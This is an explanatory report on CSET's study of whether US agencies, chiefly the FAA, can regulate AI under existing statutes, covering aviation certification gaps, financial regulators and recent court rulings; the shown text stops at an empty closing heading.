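# CSET's "Governing AI with Existing Authorities": what US agencies can already regulate, and where their powers stop

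## What the report asks and how its method works

*Governing AI with Existing Authorities: A Case Study in Commercial Aviation* is a July 2024 report by Jack Corrigan, Owen J. Daniels, Lauren Kahn and Danny Hague of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. It studies the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States by examining one regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and two places where AI could enter its field: air traffic control and the systems on board an aircraft. The report does not survey the rest of the government, although its recommendation is addressed to all of it.

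In a one-page summary, *Key Takeaways from "Governing AI With Existing Authorities"*, CSET asks whether federal agencies can govern AI with the legal powers they already hold, or whether the government needs new powers and possibly a new body to use them. Corrigan and colleagues answer that relying on existing powers is the most effective strategy, "at least in the near term", because it is quicker and the agencies already know their industries. They conclude that the FAA's powers extend to AI, but that several of its rules and procedures do not yet fit the technology. They also offer a procedure, called authorities mapping, for working out which powers apply to a given use of AI, and they intend it for many sectors besides aviation.

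### Where an agency's power comes from

A US federal agency can act only where Congress has passed a statute giving it the power to do so. Such a power is called a statutory authority. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, an article by Corrigan and Daniels for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the example of the FAA, which is responsible for "prescribing minimum standards required in the interest of safety" for aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances. The quoted words name no particular technology, so Corrigan and Daniels take the power to apply whether or not there is AI on the plane.

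A manufacturer cannot tell from a sentence like that what to build. The agency supplies the detail in regulations, which are binding rules issued under the statute. It usually publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. Before that, it is supposed to show that a problem is worth regulating and compare the costs and benefits of the alternatives. Russell Vought, then director of the White House budget office, reminded agencies of this in a memo on AI, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020). Guidance, such as policy statements and testing frameworks, ranks below regulations and ordinarily isn't binding. The rules depend on enforcement. In aviation, the strongest form of enforcement is refusing FAA certification, without which an aircraft may not legally fly.

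An agency can rewrite its own guidance and, with more effort, its own regulations. It cannot write itself a statute. So a complaint that "nobody is regulating this" can mean quite different things:

- An authority gap is a matter that no agency has the statutory power to regulate. Only Congress can fill it.
- A regulatory gap is a matter within an agency's power that its present rules and procedures handle badly. The agency can fill it alone, for instance by changing a certification procedure that ignores the quality of an AI system's training data.
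- A capacity gap is a lack of the staff, money or tests that an agency needs to use a power it has. New legal powers do nothing for it.

Corrigan and colleagues write loosely of "gaps", and of authorities, regulations and processes that may need work. This reference report sorts their findings under its own three labels because the remedies differ so much, and because a finding that the FAA has "enough authority" rules out only an authority gap.

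### One new agency or many old ones

The report grew out of a debate that had been going on in Washington since the spring of 2023. One side favored a centralized approach, which gives AI oversight to one new or lead body. The best-known version was the framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, unveiled in September 2023. According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies would register with an independent oversight body if they developed models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, or "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. To get a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and it might share enforcement with state attorneys general.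 Its staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules to guard against industry influence.

Supporters of a central body argue that a general-purpose technology needs a regulator with a broad remit, and that a single organization can adjust the rules more easily as the technology changes. CSET's executive director told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that "we may need to create a new" agency to check how AI is used and to license it, as CSET noted in a comment on the senators' framework.

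The sector-based approach leaves AI to the regulators of the industries in which people use it. The Food and Drug Administration regulates AI in medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates AI in cockpits, and no agency regulates AI as such. Corrigan and colleagues cite Senate testimony from May 2023 by Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, for the underlying idea that AI is a multipurpose tool and regulation should target its uses.

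Corrigan and colleagues add that the two approaches are "not mutually exclusive", and that most of the major frameworks of the preceding year mixed them. This point deserves more weight than the one paragraph they give it, because the choice is usually framed in a way that confuses which body should do the work with the separate question of whether that body needs a new statute. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Regulatory Options Memo* (2023) had already listed three possible homes for a new AI authority: a standalone agency, an office inside an existing department, and a unit in the Executive Office of the President.

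Blumenthal and Hawley later moved toward the middle. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the Senate that September, would put an evaluation program for advanced AI in the existing Department of Energy. It would also create a very large new power by barring developers from deploying an advanced model commercially until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. That same month, another Senate measure proposed having the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators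 move to force AI companies to disclose more*. Both plans would use existing agencies but would still need Congress to pass them.

### An earlier attempt at a map

Either way, it helps to know what powers the agencies have now. The first Trump administration tried to find out through Executive Order 13859, signed in February 2019, which told agencies with regulatory powers to review how those powers applied to AI in the private sector. Vought's memo, M-21-06, was supposed to explain how to do the review, but it came out in November 2020, about 16 months late. It gave agencies until May 17, 2021 to fill in and publish a template with five headings: statutes authorizing the agency to regulate AI, AI-related information it already collected from companies, priority uses of AI, existing rules that hindered AI, and planned regulatory action.

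Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, then researchers at Stanford, searched for the agencies' plans in October and November 2022. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023) reports that five of the 41 agencies that seemed to fall under the order had posted one: the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services (HHS) and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Agency for International Development. The Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, had not.

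The figure of 41 is an estimate. Neither the order nor the memo named the agencies that had to reply, and Lawrence and colleagues got no answer when they asked a member of the responsible White House committee. So they counted the cabinet-level departments and agencies, 19 independent regulators and the Agency for International Development. They could also see only public documents, so an agency might have submitted a plan without posting it, though the memo required posting. The response looks poor even with these two caveats.

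HHS gave by far the fullest reply. It listed 11 statutes that directly or indirectly let it regulate AI, more than 32 active collections of AI-related information, 12 priority uses, 10 regulatory barriers and four planned actions. Corrigan and colleagues, who call HHS "one of the few" to respond, note that its statutes covered matters such as civil rights, education and safe industry practices without mentioning AI. There were four other plans, and those from Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency had some substance, so the Center for American Progress, a think tank, overstates the case when it says that only HHS complied.

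The Energy Department's plan had "None" under every heading. Lawrence and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that all the agencies seriously looked for their powers, and they attribute the wider failure mostly to thin staffing, weak leadership and vague instructions. The template's wording may also have contributed, because it asked for statutes that authorize regulations "specifically on the development and use of AI applications". Read literally, that excludes nearly every old statute, since Congress wrote those without AI in mind, so an official with broad powers over a whole industry could honestly answer "None". HHS read the question broadly and produced a long list. CSET's method adopts the broad reading by having the mapper look for general powers that happen to cover AI.

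The two exercises also had different aims. Vought told agencies to avoid steps that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", and one of the five headings covered obstacles to AI. Corrigan and colleagues look for powers that agencies can use. The memo left out the government's own use of AI, which would exclude much of air traffic control, since the FAA runs that service itself.

The Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group, also took up this unfinished job. They searched the statutes of the labor, education, housing and financial regulators, among others, and made more than 80 recommendations. Their project covers many more agencies than CSET's, but CSET adds an explicit procedure that others could repeat.

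### The mapping, step by step

The procedure narrows from the whole economy to a particular use of AI, then from the whole government to the authorities relevant to that use. The table shows the steps Corrigan and colleagues followed, with onboard systems as the example in the later rows.

| Step | What the mapper looks for | What CSET chose or found |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | An industry likely to adopt AI | Transportation |
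| Subdomain | A part of that industry with possible uses for AI | Commercial aviation |
| AI use | A task where AI has arrived or may soon | Air traffic control; onboard systems |
| Department | The department with jurisdiction over the sector | Department of Transportation |
| Agency | The component that oversees the subdomain | FAA |
| Office | The unit responsible for that use | Aircraft Certification Service |
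| Statute | The powers behind that unit's oversight | Power to certify aircraft, in Title 49 of the US Code |
| Existing rules | Regulations, policies and processes that AI would run into | Software assurance, the process of showing that software does what its requirements say and nothing unsafe |
| Gaps | Places where the powers or the rules fall short | Assurance methods that presume repeatable results |

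The rows down to "office" are mostly ordinary research that a patient person with an organization chart could finish in a few days. The work gets harder at the statute, where the mapper has to decide whether language written for other machines covers a machine-learning system. Corrigan and colleagues reason that because the Aircraft Certification Service regulates all the technology built into a commercial aircraft, it has jurisdiction over an onboard AI system. This reasoning is convincing when the AI is a component of something an agency already regulates. It is less helpful for a standalone product, and Corrigan and colleagues concede that some chatbots may not fit neatly under any agency.

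"Governing AI with Existing Authorities" keeps the last two steps of its method separate from the analysis of the statute. This separation is the most useful part of the method, because an agency can have the legal power to act even if its current procedures would miss a dangerous AI system. To find out whether they would, the person doing the mapping has to read the procedures and identify the assumptions about software in each one.

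The mapping can also be done in reverse, starting from an agency. Corrigan and colleagues imagine an adviser to the secretary of transportation who wants to know where to begin. The adviser would list the department's components and the area each one covers, then the uses of AI in each area, then the powers each component holds, and then how far those powers apply to AI. This order is natural for someone inside an agency, and it is roughly what Executive Order 13859 called for.

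Starting from a use of AI is a better way to find authority gaps than starting from an agency, though "Governing AI with Existing Authorities" does not mention this. Someone who starts from a use may search the whole government and find no agency responsible for it, while someone who starts from an agency sees only the uses within its authority and so misses any that no agency covers. Even if all 41 agencies had answered Vought's memo in full, their plans could have omitted such uses.

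### Limits that the authors state

Corrigan and colleagues wrote the method for an "informed but non-expert" user, meaning a policymaker, regulator or researcher who understands the basics of AI but not the technical details. They took the role of that user themselves. They call the process "by no means comprehensive" and say the aviation analysis is not exhaustive. They expect that they missed some authorities and legal tools that aviation specialists would know.

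If the report overlooked some of the FAA's powers, its main finding that the agency has enough power still stands, because the agency has more than reported. Such an oversight could make the list of regulatory gaps wrong, though, since a specialist might know of a rule or an office practice that already covers one of them. The main finding could be wrong if the report read a statute more broadly than a court would, and a non-expert is poorly placed to catch that mistake.

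"Governing AI with Existing Authorities" also acknowledges that a method built around existing agencies "inherently espouses a sector-based approach". It does not measure whether that approach works better than creating a new body. It uses aviation as its case partly because federal regulation there has a long precedent and the dangers are plain, which makes existing powers easier to find. The mapping can show that a particular agency has the power to act on a particular use of AI, but the claim that this is better than creating a new body needs separate arguments about speed and expertise.

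## What the FAA's powers cover and where its rules fall short

The Federal Aviation Administration runs the country's air traffic control service, where it would use AI itself, and regulates the aircraft that private companies build, where it decides whether others may use AI. Corrigan and colleagues chose one use of AI from each job. The powers for both jobs come from Title 49 of the US Code, which contains the federal transportation statutes. Corrigan and colleagues cite "§ 445" and "§ 447", but those are chapter numbers. Chapter 445 covers facilities, staff and research, chapter 447 covers safety regulation, and the powers are in sections with five-digit numbers.

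### Air traffic control

More than 14,000 FAA controllers handle over 45,000 flights on an average day. AI could forecast how crowded a block of airspace will become, suggest routes, or redraw the sectors that individual controllers manage.

Section 44505 lets the FAA's administrator "develop, alter, test, and evaluate systems, procedures, facilities, and devices" for safe and efficient navigation and air traffic control. The administrator can also set performance requirements for those systems and select the ones that best serve that purpose. Section 44506 lets the FAA develop training methods for the people who use the systems and study how "computer-aided decision-making" affects controllers' workload and performance.

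Congress described these systems by their purpose, not by how they work. A program that forecasts congestion is a system for traffic control whether an engineer wrote its formulas or a computer fitted them to past flights. To exclude AI, a court would have to add a limit that the text does not contain. Corrigan and colleagues conclude that current authorities "appear to be equipped" for AI in air traffic control. They could have been firmer, since the FAA needs no power over anyone else to reject a tool for its own control rooms. Section 44506 is weaker because it lets the FAA find out whether an AI adviser makes controllers worse at their jobs but does not require the agency to act on what it finds.

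### Onboard systems

Most flight software today contains no machine learning. The flight management system, which handles navigation and performance from takeoff to landing, follows aerodynamic models that engineers defined in advance. The pilot has to step in when conditions fall outside those models. AI might widen the range of conditions the aircraft can handle alone. Airbus has tested a system that diverts and lands the plane if the pilots become incapacitated, and is testing AI that would let an airliner fly with one pilot instead of two.

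Sections 44702, 44704 and several related sections let the FAA certify aircraft designs, their production and the finished aircraft. Section 44703 and nearby sections let it license pilots and approve their training. Like the air traffic control provisions, these sections don't mention specific technologies, so both powers extend to AI.

The FAA reads its powers the same way. In July 2024, the same month as the CSET report, it published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a plan for approving AI in aircraft. It has a precedent in the latest standards for collision-avoidance equipment, which use risk models developed through machine learning. The agency left the societal effects of AI out of the roadmap because it sees its authority as limited to promoting safe flight. Biased training data still concern the FAA when they affect safety, for example if a pilot-health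 monitor works better for some ethnic groups than others. By the same logic, the FAA could reject a single-pilot cockpit as unsafe, but probably not because pilots would lose their jobs.

### A system that lands the plane

Suppose a manufacturer builds a system to land an airliner after both pilots lose consciousness. The system finds the runway in camera images using a neural network, which is a large set of numerical weights fitted to example data. The FAA's legal authority here is clear. An aircraft that already has a standard airworthiness certificate must be recertified before it can incorporate AI, and the FAA can refuse to recertify it.

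It is much harder to see how the FAA could justify approving a system that can take over the controls. Engineers first work out what would happen if the system failed, then assign it one of five design assurance levels, which determine how much scrutiny it gets. This system would probably belong at or near the strictest level, because it could crash a working aircraft by switching on at the wrong moment. The manufacturer then has to go through software assurance. According to Corrigan and colleagues, who draw on a 2022 FAA research plan, that process presumes "repeatable and deterministic results", "complete traceability of system requirements" and repeatable tests across typical inputs.

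Determinism is the requirement that a learned model comes closest to meeting. The manufacturer can freeze the weights before installing the system, and the same image should then produce the same output each time. Corrigan and colleagues argue that static methods will not work for a technology that is "continuously learning and adapting", but the FAA uses "learning AI" only for systems that keep changing in service. It calls a frozen system "learned AI" and treats it as deterministic. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European standards group working on AI, describes such software as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The FAA's distinction is more useful here. Even so, repeatability is less reassuring than it is with ordinary code, because no two approaches to a runway produce identical images, and a difference too small for a pilot to notice could change the output. Getting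 the same result from a repeated test therefore may not show how the system will perform on the next approach.

Traceability, the ability to follow any line of code back to the requirement that explains it, fails more completely. In ordinary engineering, the requirement to land safely leads to a requirement to locate the runway within a certain margin, then to requirements for each piece of software, and finally to the code. With a neural network, this chain breaks near the bottom, where the FAA describes thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic that nobody can trace to a higher requirement. Engineers can still trace the conventional program that runs the network, but this lets them check only that the computer is applying the weights correctly, not whether the weights are good.

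Learned systems that use camera images are also hard to test thoroughly. An engineer can test an altimeter's lowest and highest readings and the values on either side of each threshold, but camera images have no such range. If ten features of the scene, such as sun angle and rainfall, could each take just ten values, there would be ten billion combinations. Engineers also normally list the ways a part can fail and trace the effects of each, but the FAA warns that a learned system's abnormal behavior may not be identifiable in advance.

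The practices that Corrigan and colleagues describe include no scrutiny of training data. This omission is serious because the data's content "essentially becomes the system specification", according to *AI FLIGHT PLAN* (2025), a guide from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group. If the data include few examples of snow-covered runways, the system may misjudge one even if every line of code is correct. The association suggests choosing data that match the conditions in which the system will operate, and using physics-based models to create artificial examples of rare situations. The manufacturer would then have to show that those examples were realistic enough.

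The FAA and NASA are exploring a looser framework, called Overarching Properties, for cases like this. Instead of following fixed steps, the manufacturer argues that it has described the right behavior (intent), that the system behaves that way (correctness), and that nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm (innocuity). The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge. Another idea is to have conventional software monitor the AI's output and switch to a backup when it goes out of bounds. The FAA asks why, if the backup can guarantee safety, it isn't the primary system. That question is especially hard to answer for the emergency lander, because no conscious pilot can take over.

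The FAA describes this regulatory gap more precisely than Corrigan and colleagues do. Its binding regulations require that a system perform its intended function and that any failures stay within acceptable limits. The agency expects those regulations to be adequate for learned AI, but says its guidance for software and complex hardware is not. The legal changes are therefore fairly easy, and the delay comes from not knowing what the new guidance should contain. The FAA thinks systems that keep learning in flight may need new regulations, and has made them a low priority.

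### Pilots, controllers and the FAA's double role

Certification also has to cover the people who work with the aircraft. Automation has made flying safer overall, but Corrigan and colleagues point out that it can make the remaining problems harder to diagnose, because pilots have to work out how the aircraft is responding as well as what is happening outside. An opaque AI system would make diagnosis harder still. It might respond differently in two situations that look the same to the crew, who would have no way of knowing why.

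Corrigan and colleagues want pilot training to cover these limits and automation bias, people's tendency to accept whatever an automated system recommends. The FAA could require this now, because it approves airline courses and the training that manufacturers develop for each new aircraft. It would treat most such issues as ordinary human-factors problems, unless AI introduces a risk that other automation lacks. That seems sensible for a confusing display, but less so for unexplained changes in behavior.

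Controllers need similar training, and they may have more work at first while they get used to the tools. Under a standing FAA order, they are to prefer automated procedures when workload, communications and equipment permit. The FAA wrote the order for conventional automation. Applying it unchanged to AI recommendations could encourage the bias that the training is supposed to reduce.

The FAA's double role in air traffic control is harder to fix. The agency typically helps develop ground systems such as radars and computers, tests them, certifies them as safe and operates them. For aircraft equipment, it only certifies what someone else designed. Critics have long seen a conflict of interest in how the FAA handles ground systems, and AI that combines data from many ground and airborne systems would have to go through both processes. This problem does not fit any of the three kinds of gap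 very well. The FAA has the power to act and could improve its internal reviews, but critics object that it certifies systems it also helps develop and operates.

### What the 737 MAX shows about legal power

Boeing traditionally gave its pilots the final say over automation, while Airbus lets the system enforce hard limits. On the 737 MAX, Boeing made the flight software harder for pilots to override, and the change played a direct role in two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The software was conventional automation, not machine learning. According to Corrigan and colleagues, investigators found that Boeing had not given pilots adequate notice, training or guidance.

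The FAA had legal power over all of this. It could have withheld the certificate or demanded more pilot training. But section 44702, which lets the FAA issue certificates, also lets it delegate certification work, and manufacturers' employees had been doing part of that work on the agency's behalf for years. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned in 2015 that the FAA had no effective staffing model or risk-based oversight for the delegation program. In 2021 the inspector general concluded that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight of the 737 MAX 8.

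This one aircraft shows that the FAA's authority is a weak assurance on its own. It does not prove that delegation always fails, and an agency that certified every part itself would need far more staff. AI is likely to make the problem worse, because the manufacturer will have the training data, the test results and most of the people who understand them. Corrigan and colleagues doubt that the FAA has enough expertise to judge whether a company did its delegated testing properly, which is a gap in capacity rather than authority.

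By mid-2024, the FAA had hired a chief adviser on machine learning and several certification specialists with AI experience. It said it would be directly involved in AI projects because they are novel. It also planned to train the outside designees who do certification work, so it evidently expects to keep relying on them.

### Did Congress leave AI out?

Corrigan and colleagues write that "few or no" laws or regulations deal directly with AI in aviation. That claim needs checking against the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, which President Biden signed on May 16, two months before their report came out.

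The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization* (2024) describes no provision specifically about AI, but it is a short summary of a very large act and may omit a minor one. Corrigan and colleagues mention a 2023 House bill that would have made the FAA review AI technologies for airports and report to Congress. Such a provision would put AI in a statute without regulating any use of it. They also rely on the FAA's 2022 research plan for certifying AI, which the agency wrote in response to section 741 of the previous reauthorization act (2018). That section concerned the certification of new technologies in general. The claim is accurate if it means that Congress had set no safety rules for AI in aircraft, but it understates how much existing aviation law is relevant to AI.

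According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 act also clarifies that the FAA has exclusive authority to regulate the cybersecurity of civilian aircraft, which would include protecting an onboard AI system from attack. The act requires reviews of how the FAA certifies aircraft types, and ethics training for manufacturers' employees who do delegated certification work. It also widens the definition of the air traffic control system to include services from third parties. Congress made that change with low-altitude drone traffic in mind, but the FAA has since turned to a private company for its largest AI project.

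### Progress on aircraft by late 2026

The FAA's roadmap took a while to appear. An advisory committee recommended work on AI assurance in 2022, and the agency began writing in May 2023, according to Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, a presentation by the agency's chief adviser on machine learning. The roadmap favors starting with lower-risk uses, such as small drones and experimental aircraft, and working up to airliners. It set these targets:

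| Planned step | FAA's target |
|---|---|
| Draft policy asking applicants to disclose AI early | Late 2024 |
| Draft list of issues for the FAA and applicants to discuss | Late 2024 |
| Training on AI safety for staff and outside designees | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Research on unexpected behavior in learned systems | Late 2025 |
| Position papers with stable policy for particular uses | Early 2026 |
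| Advisory circulars, which give general guidance on compliance | No date |

For the most safety-critical learned systems, the FAA thought internationally agreed methods "might be possible in three to five years", or 2027 to 2029. The emergency lander would have to wait for those methods. Until then, the agency and each applicant work out criteria in project-specific papers. This lets work begin, but a company cannot know in advance what evidence will be enough.

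Much depends on an industry standard that SAE International, an engineering standards body, is writing with EUROCAE. Their joint committee, formed in 2019, began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why engineers cannot reliably use existing standards for AI. The new standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, is supposed to supply the missing methods for machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31. Worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027. After the standard is published, the FAA will still have to accept it as a way of meeting its rules.

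*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report dated June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence. But the research behind it ran from 2021 to 2024, so its conclusion may be out of date.

According to Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, the FAA did not forecast how fast aviation would adopt AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency did in its own roadmap, which Weitering reports anticipated AI assistance for pilots and human-AI teaming this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

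### AI in air traffic control

The FAA has moved much faster with its own operations. In June 2026 it chose Air Space Intelligence, a Boston startup, to build a planning tool called SMART and its underlying data system. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). SMART analyzes airline schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict congestion, and the FAA then coordinates routes and departure times with the airlines. The FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), says the software can identify delays days, weeks or months ahead.

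The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that operational validation of the FAA's SMART airspace tool would begin in the fall and that the tool would be fully implemented by the end of 2028. The first demonstration would cover en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. By early October, the Transportation Department was rolling out the tool at Washington-area airports.

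SMART supports what Corrigan and colleagues say about the FAA's powers, since section 44505 describes developing and selecting such a system. It is also a fairly cautious place to start, because the tool adjusts plans before departure and controllers still keep aircraft apart in the air. A bad forecast would most likely cause delays, though it could also send too much traffic to one controller. Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that critics instead complain that the program will not solve the bigger problems in air traffic control.

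The safeguards are less clear than the legal power. The FAA's 2024 roadmap excludes AI that makes the use of airspace more efficient, which is SMART's main purpose, so its planned assurance methods were not meant for this tool. In August, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued a policy on its own staff's use of AI, with directives that its agencies must follow throughout a system's life, but this leaves the department checking itself. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had been skeptical of the Washington rollout, said a conversation with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026). Bedford may well have had good answers, but he runs the agency that is buying the tool and will use it.

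## The argument for using existing powers first, and the objections

The FAA's legal powers reach AI on aircraft and in control rooms, although its guidance has not caught up. Corrigan and colleagues use that finding to support a much larger claim, that agencies across the government should rely on the powers they already hold, at least in the near term. Their argument comes down to four premises:

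1. Nearly every industry that uses AI already has a federal regulator.
2. Many of those regulators' statutes name no technology, so they cover AI.
3. Agencies can use existing powers sooner than the government can build a new agency.
4. Teaching AI to industry experts is easier than teaching every industry to AI experts.

The aviation study is good evidence that the powers exist in one industry. It offers almost no evidence about speed, and its findings on expertise partly weaken the case for using existing powers first.

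### Does every industry have a regulator with enough power?

Corrigan and colleagues write that agencies can already regulate "virtually all major sectors of the economy", and that other regulators will probably be in the FAA's position. A study of the FAA alone can't establish either claim, especially since the FAA can keep any uncertified aircraft on the ground and many agencies have no power that strong.

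*How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a broader 2024 survey by Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues from the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, makes 80-odd recommendations. These show that usable powers turn up in very different places, but not how common such powers are, because the survey took a sample of agencies and looked for where legal authority and practical ideas overlapped most. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues also did not analyze the risk of losing in court, though they call that analysis "a necessary precursor to action", and some of their proposals might not survive a lawsuit. The survey and CSET's report aren't fully independent, since CSET thanks Dobbs-Allsopp and a co-author, Adam Conner, for feedback on its report.

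The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, provides a better test. Its May 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers seven federal financial regulators. Officials at most of them told GAO that their statutory powers were generally sufficient to supervise AI for now, and several industry groups and financial institutions agreed. Officials may be poor judges of their own powers, but these agencies had also been using them. Since fiscal year 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had issued 17 formal notices about problems with banks' AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought at least eight AI-related enforcement actions in 2023 and 2024, some against parties that had made false claims about using AI.

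The exception is the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions and has a true gap in its authority. Few credit unions can afford to build AI, so they buy it from outside suppliers and use it for loan decisions, customer support and risk management. When a bank buys AI this way, its regulator can examine the supplier's service as though the bank performed it on its own premises. The NCUA can ask a credit union how it manages its supplier, but the Federal Credit Union Act gives it no power to examine the supplier.

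The NCUA also has a regulatory gap. Its guidance on managing model risk covers only models of interest-rate risk, and the agency last updated it in October 2016. GAO told the NCUA to fix the guidance and told Congress to consider granting the power the agency lacks.

GAO first made that recommendation to Congress in 2015. According to FedScoop's *Financial regulators would get more authority over tech providers under House bill*, the NCUA had temporary oversight of suppliers, but it lapsed. An earlier bill to restore it passed committee two Congresses ago but never reached a vote of the full House. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, tried again in 2026 with a bill that would also cover the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which lacks the same oversight.

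The premise that nearly every industry has a regulator holds up well in finance, but a regulator's powers may not cover every company involved. The credit union regulator, for example, has no authority over the company that built the credit unions' lending model. A list showing only which agency regulates each industry would miss this gap.

### Old statutes in court

Regulators asserted the second premise before CSET did. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," said Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in 2023. That is surely right about fraud or discrimination, which are illegal whatever tool the offender uses. It is less certain when an agency wants to write new rules for AI under an old statute, because two lines of Supreme Court decisions have made that harder. The main text of the CSET report doesn't discuss either line of decisions.

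In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. It ended that deference in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find the agency's view persuasive, but they don't have to accept it. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "reasonable" standards, and courts then check that the agency has stayed within the limits Congress set.

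The major questions doctrine applies to fewer cases, with much larger stakes. An agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance has to point to clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. In 2022 the Court used this reasoning to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old section of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. Earlier that year it blocked a workplace-safety rule that would have made large employers require COVID-19 vaccination or testing, because the statute covered workplace dangers rather than those people face everywhere.

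A statute is now more open to legal challenge for being vague about an agency's power than for not mentioning AI. The FAA's statute doesn't mention neural networks, but it clearly authorizes the agency to certify aircraft and set minimum safety standards, so a judge has little to interpret. The FTC's main power, over "unfair or deceptive" practices, is much more open-ended. It easily covers a company that lies about what its AI can do. But if the FTC used it to require a license for every large AI model, it would be claiming control of an industry that Congress never assigned to it, and it would probably lose in court. Agencies are most exposed when they use broad powers like this to regulate AI in general rather than AI in a product or practice they already oversee. They are somewhat less exposed when a rule depends on a disputed definition, such as whether an AI developer counts as a bank's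 "service provider". Under *Chevron*, courts would have accepted the agency's answer if it was reasonable.

In *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers’ efforts*, an article for Fortune that July, CSET's Murdick and Daniels concede that the ruling will raise questions about how agencies understand their powers. They still recommend using existing powers over writing new regulations, and add that companies should report AI incidents and that judges need to learn about AI. Murdick, CSET's executive director, had told Congress a year earlier that a new agency might be necessary. The article's best point is that a partisan Congress can hardly write an unambiguous law about a complex technology. If so, a new AI agency would have to defend its own unclear statute before the same judges. The warning is fair, though Congress could avoid much of the trouble by stating the agency's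 main power in one clear sentence.

Daniels and Corrigan went further in a FedScoop article, *AI won’t pause for the election, and AI regulation shouldn’t either*. They suggest that agencies using existing rules may face fewer legal challenges from AI companies. That is plausible when an agency applies a regulation already on its books. It doesn't help much where there is a regulatory gap, because the agency has to write a new rule, and companies' lawsuits usually target new rules. Old rules have also become easier to attack. Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Court held in *Corner Post* that the usual six-year deadline for such lawsuits starts when a rule injures the business, so a new company can challenge many decades-old regulations.

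### Quick to start and quick to undo

Corrigan and colleagues argue that a new AI agency would "likely take years to fully fund and staff", and longer to establish itself in Washington. Events since then have supported this premise. More than two years later, Congress has not created such an agency, so any existing agency that had waited for Congress to settle the matter before acting on AI would still be waiting. The NCUA's decade-long wait for a modest power suggests how long Congress could take to grant a major one.

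But existing powers let an agency block a product or punish a firm much faster than they let it approve a safe product that would benefit the public. The SEC could charge a firm with lying about AI under rules it already had. The FAA could refuse to certify an AI landing system tomorrow. To approve one, it needs methods that engineers are still working out, and having an old statute doesn't speed up that work.

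They can also disappear quickly if they depend on the president. Corrigan and colleagues name talent and testing and evaluation (T&E) as the two things every agency needs before its powers are much use, and they looked to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 for progress on both. The order called for "a national surge" of AI talent into government and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop guidance for AI safety standards. Corrigan and colleagues cautioned that the order's effect "remains to be seen". President Trump revoked it in January 2025, after about 15 months. GAO covered what happened next in a separate survey of federal AI requirements, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By April 2025 the White House budget office had replaced both Biden-era memos on how agencies should use and buy AI.

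The revocation did not change any agency's statutory authority, so the FAA could certify aircraft in February 2025 as it had in December. It did remove the president's instruction to prepare for AI and much of the pressure to hire. Some AI requirements remained because Congress had written them into law. NIST, for example, still had to support technical standards and maintain a framework for managing AI risk. GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025, including some from Trump's 2019 order, which had asked agencies to map their powers and had stayed in force under Biden.

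Statutes take a long time to pass and are hard to repeal, while a president can issue or revoke an executive order quickly. That is a good reason to use existing powers while Congress deliberates, but not to put off legislation. If a new body takes years to build, waiting only delays when it could start work.

### Who knows enough to do it

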